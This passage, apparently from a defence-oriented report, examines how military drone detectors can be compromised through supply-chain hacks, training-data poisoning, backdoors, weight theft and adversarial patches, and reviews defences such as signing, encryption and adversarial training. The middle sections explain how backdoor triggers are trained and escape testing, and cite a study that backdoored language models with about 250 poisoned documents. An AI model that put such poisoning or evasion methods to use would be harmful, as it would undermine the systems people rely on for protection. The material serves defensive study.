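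An attacker can also target the site from which customers download files. CubePilot, an Australian maker of flight controllers for civilian and military drones, lost control of its internet domain on 24 July 2026. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026) explains that someone took over the domain's DNS settings, which direct visitors to the right server, and could therefore send them to a different machine. The attacker also obtained certificates for all parts of the site. Browsers use these certificates to check that a server is genuine, so even a careful customer would have seen no warning.

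CubePilot regained control the same day and had the false certificates revoked. It told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its checks, and said that earlier copies were safe. TecnoAndroid points out that nobody has confirmed that the attacker distributed altered firmware.

Russia's forces use firmware called "1001", which removes flight limits from Chinese-made DJI drones and makes them more resistant to false satellite-navigation signals. Service centres install it from laptops that receive updates from a central server. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, hackers broke into the servers that deliver the firmware, showed false messages on the laptops and then disabled the system. The firmware's Russian developers claim that about 200,000 drones have received it. They said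 that the attackers had not altered the firmware and called the risk of hidden code "extremely low", but they still advised operators to disconnect their laptops. Outsiders cannot check this, and the developers have an interest in reassuring their users.

Paulus describes how Russian military intelligence hijacked a software update from the satellite company Viasat on the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, cutting Ukrainian forces' satellite communications. Updates can also do damage by accident, as in 2024, when a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike temporarily disabled about 8.5 million devices around the world. An army whose detectors all fail after an update may not know for hours whether the cause is a mistake or an attack.

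Detectors that work without a network are harder to reach this way, and Paulus agrees that limited connectivity reduces the risk. Someone still has to bring them updates, perhaps on a laptop or a memory stick, and a false update that has reached the depot will arrive with the genuine ones. A disconnected unit may also be the last to learn that an update was bad.

### Open-source libraries and pretrained models

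According to Paulus, almost all software products contain open-source components, and the companies that use these components usually don't know who writes them. Many of the components depend on one person, who may maintain them as a hobby.

One such component is XZ Utils, a small library involved in remote access to Linux computers. Between 2022 and 2024, one or more unknown people took over maintenance of the library and inserted a backdoor, which in ordinary software means a hidden way to take control of a machine. The backdoor nearly gave them control of most of the world's servers, but others discovered it through a series of coincidences and removed it before it did any damage. A contractor that trains its detectors on rented Linux servers could have been among the victims, even if it had never heard of XZ Utils.

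An attack in December 2024 came closer to drone detection. It hit Ultralytics, a package that developers use to obtain and train several generations of YOLO. According to an analysis by the Python Package Index, which distributes the package, the attackers sent the project a proposed change whose name contained commands, and the project's automatic build system ran them. As a result, two official releases secretly installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. The public source code stayed clean because the attackers had interfered only with the step that turns it into a finished package. The project withdrew both releases, but two days later the attackers uploaded two more, apparently with an old upload key that nobody had cancelled.

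Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of computing power, so users were likely to notice it. Code that copied weights or changed one training label in a hundred would have been much harder to spot, and a computer that trains a detector usually holds both the weights and the labels. Fielded units were probably less exposed, because developers often convert a trained model into a compact form that runs without the training library.

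Contractors rarely disclose whether a fielded detector began as a public model. Published research relies heavily on public models, and Gazit and colleagues, Lenhard and colleagues, and Quaranta all used mainly or only YOLO networks. A small company with a few thousand labelled pictures has good reason to start from a public model too, because a network that already recognises edges and shapes needs far fewer drone pictures. If many contractors start from the same file, a fault in it can reach detectors that look unrelated to one another to the armies that buy them.

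Some common file formats for a pretrained model's weights can carry ordinary malicious code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. The weights themselves can also contain a hidden response, which no virus scanner would recognise because it is stored only as numbers.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the trained model behaves badly. The crudest method is to mislabel examples at random, which makes the model worse at everything. The developer will probably notice, because the detector does poorly on clean test data.

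Poisoning aimed at one type of drone is harder to notice. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 pictures of drones, of which 200 show one particular type, and someone relabels those 200 as birds. The finished detector misses that type every time and still misses 5 per cent of the others. If the test set has the same mix of drones, the overall missed detection rate is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 100% = 6.9%

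The developer sees a slightly disappointing result, which could have many innocent causes. If the test set does not include that type of drone, the rate stays at 5 per cent and nobody notices anything wrong.

A backdoor is more selective still. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small pattern on an object or a short tone in a recording, and adds training examples that pair it with the answer he wants. In training, the computer then in effect looks for weights that

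minimise Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x + t), y′)

where f is the detector, L measures its error, x is an ordinary example with its true label y, t is the trigger, and y′ is the false label. A network with millions of weights can usually satisfy both sums at once, because examples with the trigger look different from those without it. The detector learns to find drones and also to ignore any drone with the trigger.

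Testing on ordinary data does not reveal this. If a share q of the drones in the test set have the trigger, the measured missed detection rate is

(1 − q) × m + q × mₜ

where m is the rate without the trigger and mₜ the rate with it. Take 5 per cent for m and 95 per cent for mₜ. If one test drone in a thousand happened to have the trigger, the measured rate would be 5.09 per cent. If none did, it would be exactly 5 per cent. A larger test set would not help, since the trigger appears in it only if somebody puts it there.

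Testers cannot try every possible trigger pattern. A patch of 4 by 4 squares in eight colours has about 280 trillion versions, and trying them all in a single position would take about 89,000 years at 100 pictures a second. The search can be shorter in practice, because patterns that resemble the trigger often work too. With access to the model's weights, testers can also calculate which small patterns change the score most, using the same gradients that an attacker uses for evasion. A buyer who receives only a sealed box cannot make this calculation.

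Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a backdoor works in an object detector. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector of American traffic signs on pictures that included stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector did about as well on ordinary signs as an untampered one, so it would have passed routine testing, but it classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. They then reused part of the network in a detector for Swedish signs and retrained the rest on clean data. The backdoor partly survived, cutting accuracy by about 25 per cent on average when the sticker was present. A contractor that downloads a tampered network and trains it further on its own clean drone pictures may therefore keep some of the backdoor.

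In *BadDet* (2022), Chan, Dong and colleagues built backdoors into Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 detectors of everyday objects. The trigger for one type of backdoor made the detector miss an object, and the trigger for another made it report an object that was not there. A drone detector with the first type would miss an attack, and one with the second would raise false alarms whenever the opponent wanted. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors. The researchers also proposed checking each picture for triggers while the detector is running.

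These experiments used street signs and everyday photographs, in which the object fills a fair part of the picture. A small sticker on a distant drone would fade from view, as the printed patterns in evasion attacks do. A trigger in a radio signal or a sound might work better at a distance. An attacker who can plant a backdoor also has an advantage over one who has only stolen the weights. He can choose a large, simple and robust trigger and train the detector to respond to it, whereas the thief has to find an existing weakness.

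How much data an attacker has to alter is uncertain. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of every size tested, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and language models differ greatly from drone detectors. If detectors behaved similarly, however, adding more clean data would not protect a contractor, and a few hundred bad pictures in a small public dataset could compromise a detector trained on a very large collection.

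### Battlefield and crowd-sourced recordings

Recordings from the front are the best training data for military detectors. Soldiers, volunteers and companies make them, often in a hurry, and other people label them later. Ukraine requires a security check on developers who use its Brave1 Dataroom, but such a check does not show whether every recording in a data store matches its label.

If someone slipped false labels into the Dataroom, many detectors could learn the same error, including those an army had bought from different suppliers so they would not all fail together. But a shared store also lets defenders check and correct the data in one place. Without it, each company would have to find the problem in its own collection.

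Small collections are more exposed to tampering. The ground microphones in the study by Vilhurin and colleagues supplied only 441 clips of small drones, so 22 false clips would make up 5 per cent. Listeners can check a few hundred clips by ear, but most companies don't have time to check millions of video frames. Public collections that accept contributions from anyone are the easiest to corrupt, because an opponent can upload his own recordings. Developers who use these collections rarely know who made the recordings.

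Recordings can also acquire false labels without an attacker. Suppose a company uses its current detector to label new recordings and has people check only the alarms. At the miss rate that Vilhurin and colleagues measured near the front, 26 of every 100 new drone clips would enter the training set as background noise, and the next version would be trained to ignore the sounds that the old one missed. An opponent who already knows how to evade the detector would in effect poison the next version each time he did so.

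Using one sensor to label another's data, as Tong and colleagues did with a camera and a radar, creates a similar link. If a system did this continuously in the field and a drone looked like a bird on camera, the radar model would learn to classify the drone's track as a bird's. This is an inference, and none of these researchers reports that it happened.

An accidental flaw in the data can also work like a trigger. A network trained on the radar archive that Karahan and Şanlıöz examined could learn to identify birds by their smaller picture format. Testing it on pictures from the same archive would not reveal the mistake.

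An opponent also controls part of the training data because the recordings show its drones. By choosing which types to fly, how to paint them and when to change the propellers, it influences what the next version of the detector learns.

### Foreign-made parts and foreign suppliers

A detector depends on sensors such as cameras, radio receivers and microphones. Those with digital electronics contain embedded software, which the manufacturer may have written itself or bought from another company. If someone altered an infrared camera's software so that faint warm objects faded into the background, the detector would miss small drones even though its weights, thresholds and training data were all in order. A buyer who inspected only the detector would find nothing wrong. No such alteration in a counter-drone camera has come to light, and a camera that behaved this way would more likely have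 an ordinary manufacturing fault.

Paulus also warns that a foreign government can gain control of a company that already supplies an army, and that engineers who work for a subcontractor abroad may have to obey local disclosure laws. She cites, for example, a 2024 report in The Telegraph that Belarusian engineers had built software for Britain's nuclear submarine programme. Armies often lack a complete list of the software they use, let alone of the companies behind each component. An army that doesn't buy directly from foreign companies may still receive their code through its other suppliers.

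Avoiding foreign parts altogether would be expensive, and for small drones it may be impossible in the near term, since Chinese factories make many of the components used by both sides in the war in Ukraine. It also would not have prevented the attack on Quantum Systems, a German company supplying its own country's armed forces.

A foreign supplier can also cause harm if it stops sending updates. Paulus reports that in March 2025 Ukrainian fighter jets were at risk of becoming inoperable because they depended on software updates from the United States. A drone detector's failure would be harder to notice. If its maker stopped sending updates because of sanctions, bankruptcy or a political dispute, the detector would still raise alarms for the drones it was trained to recognise, but it could miss the new ones the opponent replaced them with.

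## Protecting models at the contractor and on fielded equipment

A developer can guard its building, monitor its network and restrict which engineers can open a file. These measures do not protect a detector on equipment at the front, where the model's safeguards have to be built into the device. The enemy will still capture some devices, so developers also look for ways to make a single lost copy less valuable.

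### Five levels of security at the developer

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights in nine categories: running unauthorised code, using stolen logins, breaking access controls, finding a way around them, attacking AI software and interfaces, tapping data or isolated networks, entering buildings, going through suppliers, and recruiting or threatening people. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 methods against real targets. A company with flawless software can still lose a model to a bribed engineer, so strong protection in one category does not make up for weakness in another.

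RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Log every access |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypt the weights and keep them only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
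| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Keep the weights on physically separate machines |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the network off completely |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the highest. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

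Protecting a model against an opposing army's intelligence service would require at least level 4, which probably few detector developers can afford. RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people at level 3 and about 100 at level 4. A start-up with 40 employees would have to increase its staff by more than half just to reach level 3. If it stops at level 2, it has no systematic protection against its own employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level.

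### What changes when the model is small

RAND wrote its advice for companies whose models take up terabytes, and some of it depends on that size. One proposal would let researchers work freely with the weights on a server that sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy each of three models through that server and over an ordinary fast connection.

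| Model | Size | At 400 kilobytes an hour | At one gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 1 terabyte | About 285 years | 2.2 hours |
| Detector with ten million weights | 40 megabytes | About 4 days | A third of a second |
| Radar track classifier of Tong and colleagues | 0.7 megabytes | Under 2 hours | Under a hundredth of a second |

A stricter limit would not solve the problem. RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to less than 1 per cent of the model's size a year. For the 40-megabyte detector, that is at most about 1,100 bytes a day, or a couple of short paragraphs, so engineers could not read their test results. RAND warns that such limits may stop working if the theft of much smaller models becomes dangerous.

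Other measures work regardless of the model's size because they control who can reach the file. In one, engineers work on computers without outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring or remove electronic devices. A thief would then have to take the model out on paper. At two characters a byte and 3,000 characters a page, the 40-megabyte detector fills about 27,000 pages, but the radar classifier fills only about 450. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will round each weight to four bits, because large models still work fairly well that way. If the radar classifier did too, it would fit on 56 pages.

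Isolated networks also leak data. One expert told RAND that networks for secret and top-secret material were unintentionally connected to the outside about 300 times a year. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware, built over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. A brief accidental connection is probably too short to steal a terabyte of data, but it is long enough to steal a small detection model.

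### Copies, approvals and people

Training produces many copies of a model, because developers save the weights at intervals and engineers take versions away to test. RAND lists forgotten copies as a separate way to steal a model and mentions attackers who obtained Uber's user data from backups in a less secure part of its systems. Stray copies of a small detector are harder to prevent, since an engineer can attach the model to a message. At level 3, weights are therefore kept only in a few central locations, and staff cannot make further copies on their own.

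Sending a model to a customer requires copying it. At level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copying, and the approval covers a fixed number of copies. This protects against a single recruited or deceived engineer. If each of ten engineers has a 1 per cent chance per year of working for an opponent, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is about 0.4 per cent. The calculation assumes that the engineers act independently and that approvers check what they approve, but colleagues who trust one another may approve requests without checking.

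An attacker who controls two employees' computers can give both approvals. At level 4, RAND therefore adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that gives access to the weights, so that other staff have time to notice. A similar wait would do little harm before a quarterly detector update, but more if a new drone type had just appeared and every site needed the update that recognises it. A company could create a faster route for emergencies, but RAND lists such alternative routes among the 38 ways an attacker can get in, because companies tend to guard them less carefully.

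Logs don't stop a theft that takes a third of a second, but they can show afterwards which versions of a model someone opened, and so which ones the army should replace. Level 2 requires a log that nobody can edit. A decoy can give an earlier warning. The security team puts a fake weights file where no employee has any reason to look, and an alarm sounds when someone opens it. Decoys work as well for small files as for large ones, although many of the experts doubted that they are effective.

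Level 3 requires background checks on all staff and a thorough screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases that led to a conviction for stealing data, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports giving employees an easy way to report concerns. It also suggests that colleagues recognised no warning signs in most cases, and the figure does not cover thieves who were never caught.

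Suppliers with access to sensitive material have to meet the developer's security standard. For a drone detector, this would include the firm that labels recordings and the cloud company that hosts the training. RAND gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, where hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of personnel records. A small labelling firm may be unable to afford the required security, so the developer might have to do the labelling itself or let the firm work only on the developer's machines.

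### Why a model has to be decrypted to run

From level 2 upward, RAND recommends keeping weights on servers rather than on laptops or other local devices. An army that puts its detector on hundreds of portable sets cannot follow this rule. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that anyone who holds a device can copy a model stored on it without protection. Encryption protects the weights by scrambling them so that nobody can read them without a secret number called a key.

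However, a network only calculates correctly with its real weights. Multiplying a weight of 2 by an input of 3 should give 6, but if encryption has turned the stored 2 into a 7, the chip computes 21 and the detector's score is meaningless. The chip therefore has to decrypt the weight before it multiplies. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers, avoids this step but needs so much more computing that it is unlikely to suit a portable detector that has to analyse a new picture every few milliseconds.

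The decryption key must not lie next to the model, or a thief would copy both. Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, a preprint on protecting models in small devices, describes a way to tie a model to one device:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a model key, then encrypts the model key so that only this chip's private key can open it.
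3. When the program loads the model, a secure area of the chip recovers the model key and checks that the program is the approved one.
4. The chip decrypts the weights and multiplies them by the sensor data.

A thief who copies the storage of such a device gets only encrypted weights and a model key that he cannot decrypt. The method also adds little data to each delivery, because every set can receive the same encrypted model plus its own key package of about 256 bytes. The packages for 500 sets total about 128 kilobytes.

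The device checks the program using a digital signature, which the developer computes from the software with a private signing key. The device verifies the signature with the matching public key and refuses to run software that has changed by even one byte. Signatures also protect against false updates. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* recommends signatures or checksums for model files. A checksum is a short number computed from the file without a secret, so an intruder who replaces a file on the developer's server may be able to replace its checksum too.

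Developers should sign the version of the model that goes on the device. They often round its weights from 32 bits to 8 so that a small computer can run it, and the same survey cites experiments in which this conversion activated hidden behaviour. Signing or testing the model only before the conversion would miss the change. Signatures also fail if someone steals the signing key. According to RAND, several attackers used keys stolen from Microsoft to sign hundreds of malicious programs.

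### What secure hardware leaves open

Someone who captures a working device can wait until it has decrypted the weights. In many small computers, the main processor shares memory with the accelerator, the chip that runs the network. Naskar loaded three ordinary networks on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer, and recovered every byte of their weights from that memory. He needed administrator rights but did not have to exploit a software flaw. Encrypted storage would not have prevented this, because the weights must be readable in memory when the network runs. On a well-secured military device, the captor would first have to gain administrator rights, which Naskar assumed in his experiment.

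The usual remedy is to reserve part of the memory for a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that the operating system cannot read. In Naskar's example, a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory reserves 2 for protected work, leaving 6 for everything else. A detector's small size helps here, since 40 megabytes is only 0.5 per cent of 8 gigabytes. But the area must also hold sensor data and intermediate results, and the accelerator must be able to work inside it, which many cannot. For speed, *MirageNet* (2026) therefore keeps the keys in the secure area and most of the model encrypted outside it.

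Encrypting all memory also slows access to it. Common systems encrypt in blocks of 4,096 bytes, so an accelerator that needs 128 bytes has to fetch 32 times as much data. Naskar proposes decrypting smaller pieces on their way into the accelerator's own memory, and projects that this would reduce memory speed by only 1.6 per cent. Nobody has built this chip, and the projection leaves out some real memory delays.

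It is harder to say how well these protections would withstand an army's laboratory, because the studies exclude many of the attacks it could carry out. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* leaves out physical attacks and assumes that the secure area has no software flaws. *MirageNet* assumes that the secure area is perfect. Naskar considers an attacker who reads the memory chips directly, but not one who opens the processor, disturbs it to cause errors or measures its emissions. RAND considers such attacks difficult but within reach of skilled state services. It also reports that many experts think a model has too many weights for emissions to reveal them all, but this argument is much weaker for a small detector.

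Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 studies in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and concluded that isolating a model makes attacks harder, but that researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. About half of the defences aim to prevent model theft. None protects against misleading inputs, although about a third of the attack papers deal with them. A drone detector that is well protected against theft may therefore be as easy to fool as an unprotected one.

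Without breaking the encryption, the captor can also try model extraction, which means training a near-copy of the model on its outputs. *TT-SEAL* (2026) considers this possible even when all the weights are encrypted. If the device encrypts only some of the weights, the exposed ones can make the copy much more accurate, and attacks prepared on it are then more likely to work on the original. Partial encryption saves computing time, but a military buyer should ask which weights it leaves readable.

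### Erasing the key

A device can protect its model by erasing the decryption key when someone opens the case, or when a soldier presses a button before abandoning it. The key takes up only a few dozen bytes, and the encrypted weights are useless without it. The sensors that detect the opening need power, so a captor who drains the battery first may be able to extract the key unless the chip also loses it when the power runs out. With that safeguard, a flat battery also disables the drone detector.

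False triggers could be the larger problem. Suppose an army has 500 sets and expects to lose 1.2 intact each year, as in the earlier example. If a hard knock or a fault makes 1 per cent of the sets erase themselves each month, that is 60 a year, or 50 for every set the enemy captures. Each erasure leaves a unit without its detector until someone reloads the key, though the set could fall back on a signature library or an older, less sensitive model in the meantime. The rates are invented, and a buyer would need real ones from drop tests and field use.

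RAND includes a tamper-proof enclosure in level 5. It names a US government standard for such enclosures but doubts that meeting it would be enough, and advises companies to consult national security agencies. A commercial alternative is software that monitors for malicious activity. Periphery, a British company that supplies such software for Ukrainian drones, claims it can keep vital information safe if the enemy captures a drone, Euromaidan Press reported in 2025. The article does not describe a test of this claim.

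Protection also makes repair harder. If a mechanic replaces the main circuit board, the new chip has a different private key and cannot open the old key package, so the unit has to wait for the developer to send a new one. Letting the depot make packages would be faster, but the depot would then hold the model key, which could be stolen from there too. Sealing the device also limits what the army can examine, so it has to trust the developer's description of the model or arrange for inspectors to see it elsewhere.

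### Different weights for different customers

If ten armies use the same detector and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing a copy, there is about a 40 per cent chance each year that at least one army loses a copy, which exposes all ten. A developer can reduce this risk by training a separate version for each army. An opponent who stole one version would know the architecture of the others but not their weights.

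Earlier experiments gave different results on how much it helps to give each customer a different version of the model. Gazit and colleagues' simulated attack lost much of its effect without the target's weights, but its surrogate shared no training data with the target. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had the target's training data, and the attack lost very little of its effect. An attack built with one version would therefore probably work almost as well on the others if they were all trained on the same recordings or made by slightly adjusting one common model. To make the versions differ enough, the developer would have to leave some data out of the training of each one, which could make them all less accurate.

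Each version also needs its own tests, so the 59 flights that can rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent become 590 for ten versions. Allies who want to pool test results or lend one another equipment lose part of the benefit of buying the same product. Separate weights make most sense for customers who differ anyway, such as an airport authority and a front-line brigade.

### Marked copies

A developer can mark a model to help recognise stolen copies later. *LoREnc* (2026), a paper on encrypting models, calls such marks passive because they do not stop anyone from using the model. The developer often makes the mark by training the network to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs. In *DeepTracer* (2025), which tests this on image classifiers, the owner sends the secret inputs to a suspected copy and counts the expected answers it returns. The share of expected answers differed clearly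 enough between marked and unmarked models for 20 per cent to serve as the dividing line.

Tracing a leak requires a different mark in each customer's copy, because proof of ownership does not show who leaked the model. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) gives every copy a binary signature, and its evaluation covers 1,000 copies of models that classify pictures or generate images and text. Ten bits allow 1,024 combinations, enough to number 1,000 copies, but a single misread bit would then usually point to an innocent customer. Thirty bits allow about a billion combinations, so a random reading would match one of the 1,000 signatures about once in a million times.

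An opponent who captures two sets can compare their models' weights and try to remove any differences, which may be the mark. *A Secure Fingerprinting Framework for Distributed Image Classification* (2022) describes an earlier method that resists such collusion among customers but does not suit large numbers of them. Giving each of 500 sets its own mark would identify the exact set that leaked but would also give the opponent many differing copies to compare. One mark per depot or ally would identify the source less precisely but leave fewer differing copies to compare.

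Watermarks that use secret inputs are a benign form of backdoor. A buyer who searches a detector for backdoors may find the watermark and be unable to tell it from an attack, so the developer has to disclose it to someone on the buyer's side. The secret input should never make the detector report "no drone", because an opponent who discovered the input could use it to hide a drone.

The main limitation of marks is that the developer needs access to the suspected copy. The developer cannot query a stolen detector that an opposing army is studying on its own computers. Marks are useful when a copy turns up for sale, on a seized laptop or in a competitor's product. They may also deter an employee or customer who knows that a leak would lead back to them.

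### Keeping the newest model away from the front

An army can install its newest detector only where capture is unlikely, such as around cities and airbases, and leave an older version on equipment near the front. Having fewer copies of the newest detector makes losing one much less likely, as in the earlier comparison of 500 sets with 20, and each copy is also safer than average because it is far from the front.

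Holding back a better model does the most harm to the soldiers who face the most drones. If a forward position meets 50 drones a day, and the old model misses 16 per cent of them while the new one would miss 10, keeping the old model means missing three more drones a day, or about 90 a month. The new model also gathers no recordings from the front, where detectors have lost accuracy in the past, so the army would not discover its weaknesses there until it needed the model. Holding a model back therefore makes more sense when the new version is only slightly better, or when the army expects a large attack and wants a detector that the opponent has not had a chance to study.

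## Making detectors harder to evade and recovering after a theft

Once an opponent has the weights, guarding the file no longer helps. A developer can prepare by training a detector that is hard to fool even for someone who can study it, and after a theft can replace the stolen model with a different one. However, the thief can test attacks against any defence that came with the stolen software. Few defences withstand an adaptive attacker, meaning one who adjusts to a known defence. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that broke 13 published defences, each with an attack adapted to it.

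### Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own detector during training and shows it the attacked inputs with the correct labels. In general form, the computer looks for weights w that

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the detector with weights w, L is its error, x is a recording with its label y, and δ is a disturbance no larger than ε. The "max" plays the attacker and finds the worst disturbance for the current weights. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the error that remains.

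The invented detector with three inputs shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its weights were 2, −3 and 0.1, and the attacker could change each input by up to 0.1, so he could lower the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 0.1) = 0.51. Adversarial training tends to produce weights that keep this maximum drop small compared with the gap between the scores of drones and birds. The detector may therefore rely less on an input that separates the two well but is easy to disturb.

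In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB tested how long the protection lasts. They used the weights of a YOLOv10 person detector to calculate a patch that hides a person from it. They then trained the detector further on pictures in which each person had a 25 per cent chance of wearing the patch. A much higher chance might cause false alarms by teaching the detector that the patch is part of a person, while a much lower one would give little protection.

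Hardening reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, with AP on pictures without patches falling from 0.59 to 0.58. Bayer and colleagues average AP over several overlap requirements, most of them stricter than the one used for the radio detectors, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Plain grey squares, which only cover part of the person, lowered AP to 0.52. Every hardened detector also resisted the original patch better than the unhardened one.

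Bayer and colleagues then simulated an attacker who adapts to the hardening. They calculated a new patch from the hardened detector's weights, hardened the detector against it, and repeated this for five rounds. When they trained on only the latest patch each time, AP was on average 0.10 lower with the patches than with the grey squares, and up to 0.16 lower. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set helped, but new patches still worked. Calculating a patch took about 3.5 hours on a computer with a single gaming graphics card, so a thief with a hardened detector could have a new one the same day.

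Hardening one detector can help attackers against others. Some patches from later rounds did more damage than the first ones to 21 other, unprotected YOLO detectors. All the patches were digital, and people fill more of a picture than distant drones do, so the protection and the attacks may not carry over to drone detection.

A developer's choice of measure can also make a defence look better than it is. A detector that scores everything higher will also score attacked objects higher. *ARMOR*, the study of patches that hide cars, therefore reports both the average score for real cars and AP, which also reflects false alarms.

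There is almost no evidence on whether adversarial training protects radio-based drone detectors. Gazit and colleagues recommend it but did not test it, and a literature search found nobody who had. The closest study, *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), compares six defences, including adversarial training, for networks that recognise individual radio transmitters. The researchers tried training attacks of several strengths and kept the strength that gave the highest accuracy. A drone-detector developer would also have to choose a strength, but without knowing how much power the opponent's transmitter will have. Bayer and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on weak attacks may not withstand stronger ones.

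### Checking for abnormal inputs

A developer can also leave the detector unchanged and check pictures before they reach it. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes a filter meant to neutralise patches. It runs on the main processor of small computers such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which matters for portable sets with little spare computing power. A filter trained on known patches may miss new ones, so *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains its patch detectors on one kind of patch and tests them on others, also with added noise.

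An anomaly check can overwhelm a radio detector with false alarms. Gazit and colleagues' pipeline produces about 117 spectrograms a second, so a check that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise more than 4,000 flags an hour. The site would have to ignore isolated flags and respond only to runs of them. In Gazit and colleagues' disturbance, the transmitter repeated one short waveform about every half millisecond, and a check might look for that repetition. They recommend this kind of anomaly detection but did not test it, and an attacker who knew what the check looked for could try to avoid it.

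Some checks come with a mathematical guarantee that holds even against an adaptive attacker. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improves PatchCleanser, which masks different parts of a picture and compares the network's answers. When a mask covers the attacker's patch, the patch cannot influence that answer. For some pictures, the method can prove that no patch up to a given size will change the result, wherever it is placed.

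The original method gave this guarantee for only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent of test pictures with two networks, because an ordinary network misclassifies partly covered signs. Training on masked pictures raised the shares to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The researchers tested 2,000 pictures, and the patch covered 2.4 per cent of each.

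The guarantee is slow to compute because each picture has to pass through the network 666 times. At 5 milliseconds a pass, that takes 3.3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 45 miles per hour covers 67 metres. The object must also remain recognisable when a mask covers part of it. A mask that covers the patch would also hide a drone only a few pixels wide, so the method is probably unsuitable for distant drones.

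A defence without a guarantee can preserve ordinary accuracy and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *ODPure* (2026) protects object detectors against backdoor triggers by corrupting each picture and then reconstructing it, which is meant to destroy the trigger. The researchers also tested it against a plain white patch with no texture, a trigger that is hard for this method to destroy. In one of these tests, on Faster R-CNN, the defence raised mean average precision from 78 to 80 per cent. In another, on a YOLO detector, the attack still succeeded 62.3 per cent of the time.

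### Groups of differing models

An attack that fools one detector may fail on another, so a site could run several and raise an alarm if any of them reports a drone. This helps most against an attacker without access to the models. A thief who takes the software from one device has every model on it and can calculate a single disturbance that works on the whole group, as Gazit and colleagues did with five surrogate models.

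Developers would therefore need models that do not share weaknesses. Shan and colleagues tested three methods of training such models on image classification. They deployed one model at a time and assumed that attackers stole each in turn. They counted a replacement as safe as long as attacks calculated from all the earlier models succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time. On average, the three methods withstood between 0.1 and 1.8 thefts, depending on the task and the type of attack. One of them also varied the architecture and the training algorithm at random, which improved the average by less than 0.2 thefts.

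The loss of ordinary accuracy was much larger than in Bayer and colleagues' experiment. On a task with ten types of object, the three methods reached 84 to 88 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for a standard model. On a task with 1,000 types, they reached 68 to 72 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent. Models that learn the same task from the same pictures are hard to make different from one another, so a site gets more variety from detectors that read different sensors.

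### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, has run two programmes on attacks that fool trained models. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks defined in advance. It wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

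GARD's most durable results are the tools listed on DARPA's page *GARD*. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can test a defence against known attacks in realistic scenarios and repeat the test under changed conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside the programme, contains software for evasion, poisoning and model extraction (DARPA, 2021). APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings.

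Researchers still use these tools, but not all of them suit drone detection. *DisPatch* (2025) tests a patch defence on APRICOT's 873 test pictures. APRICOT's patches are meant to make detectors report objects that are not there, so a good result is only weak evidence that the defence works against patches that hide a drone.

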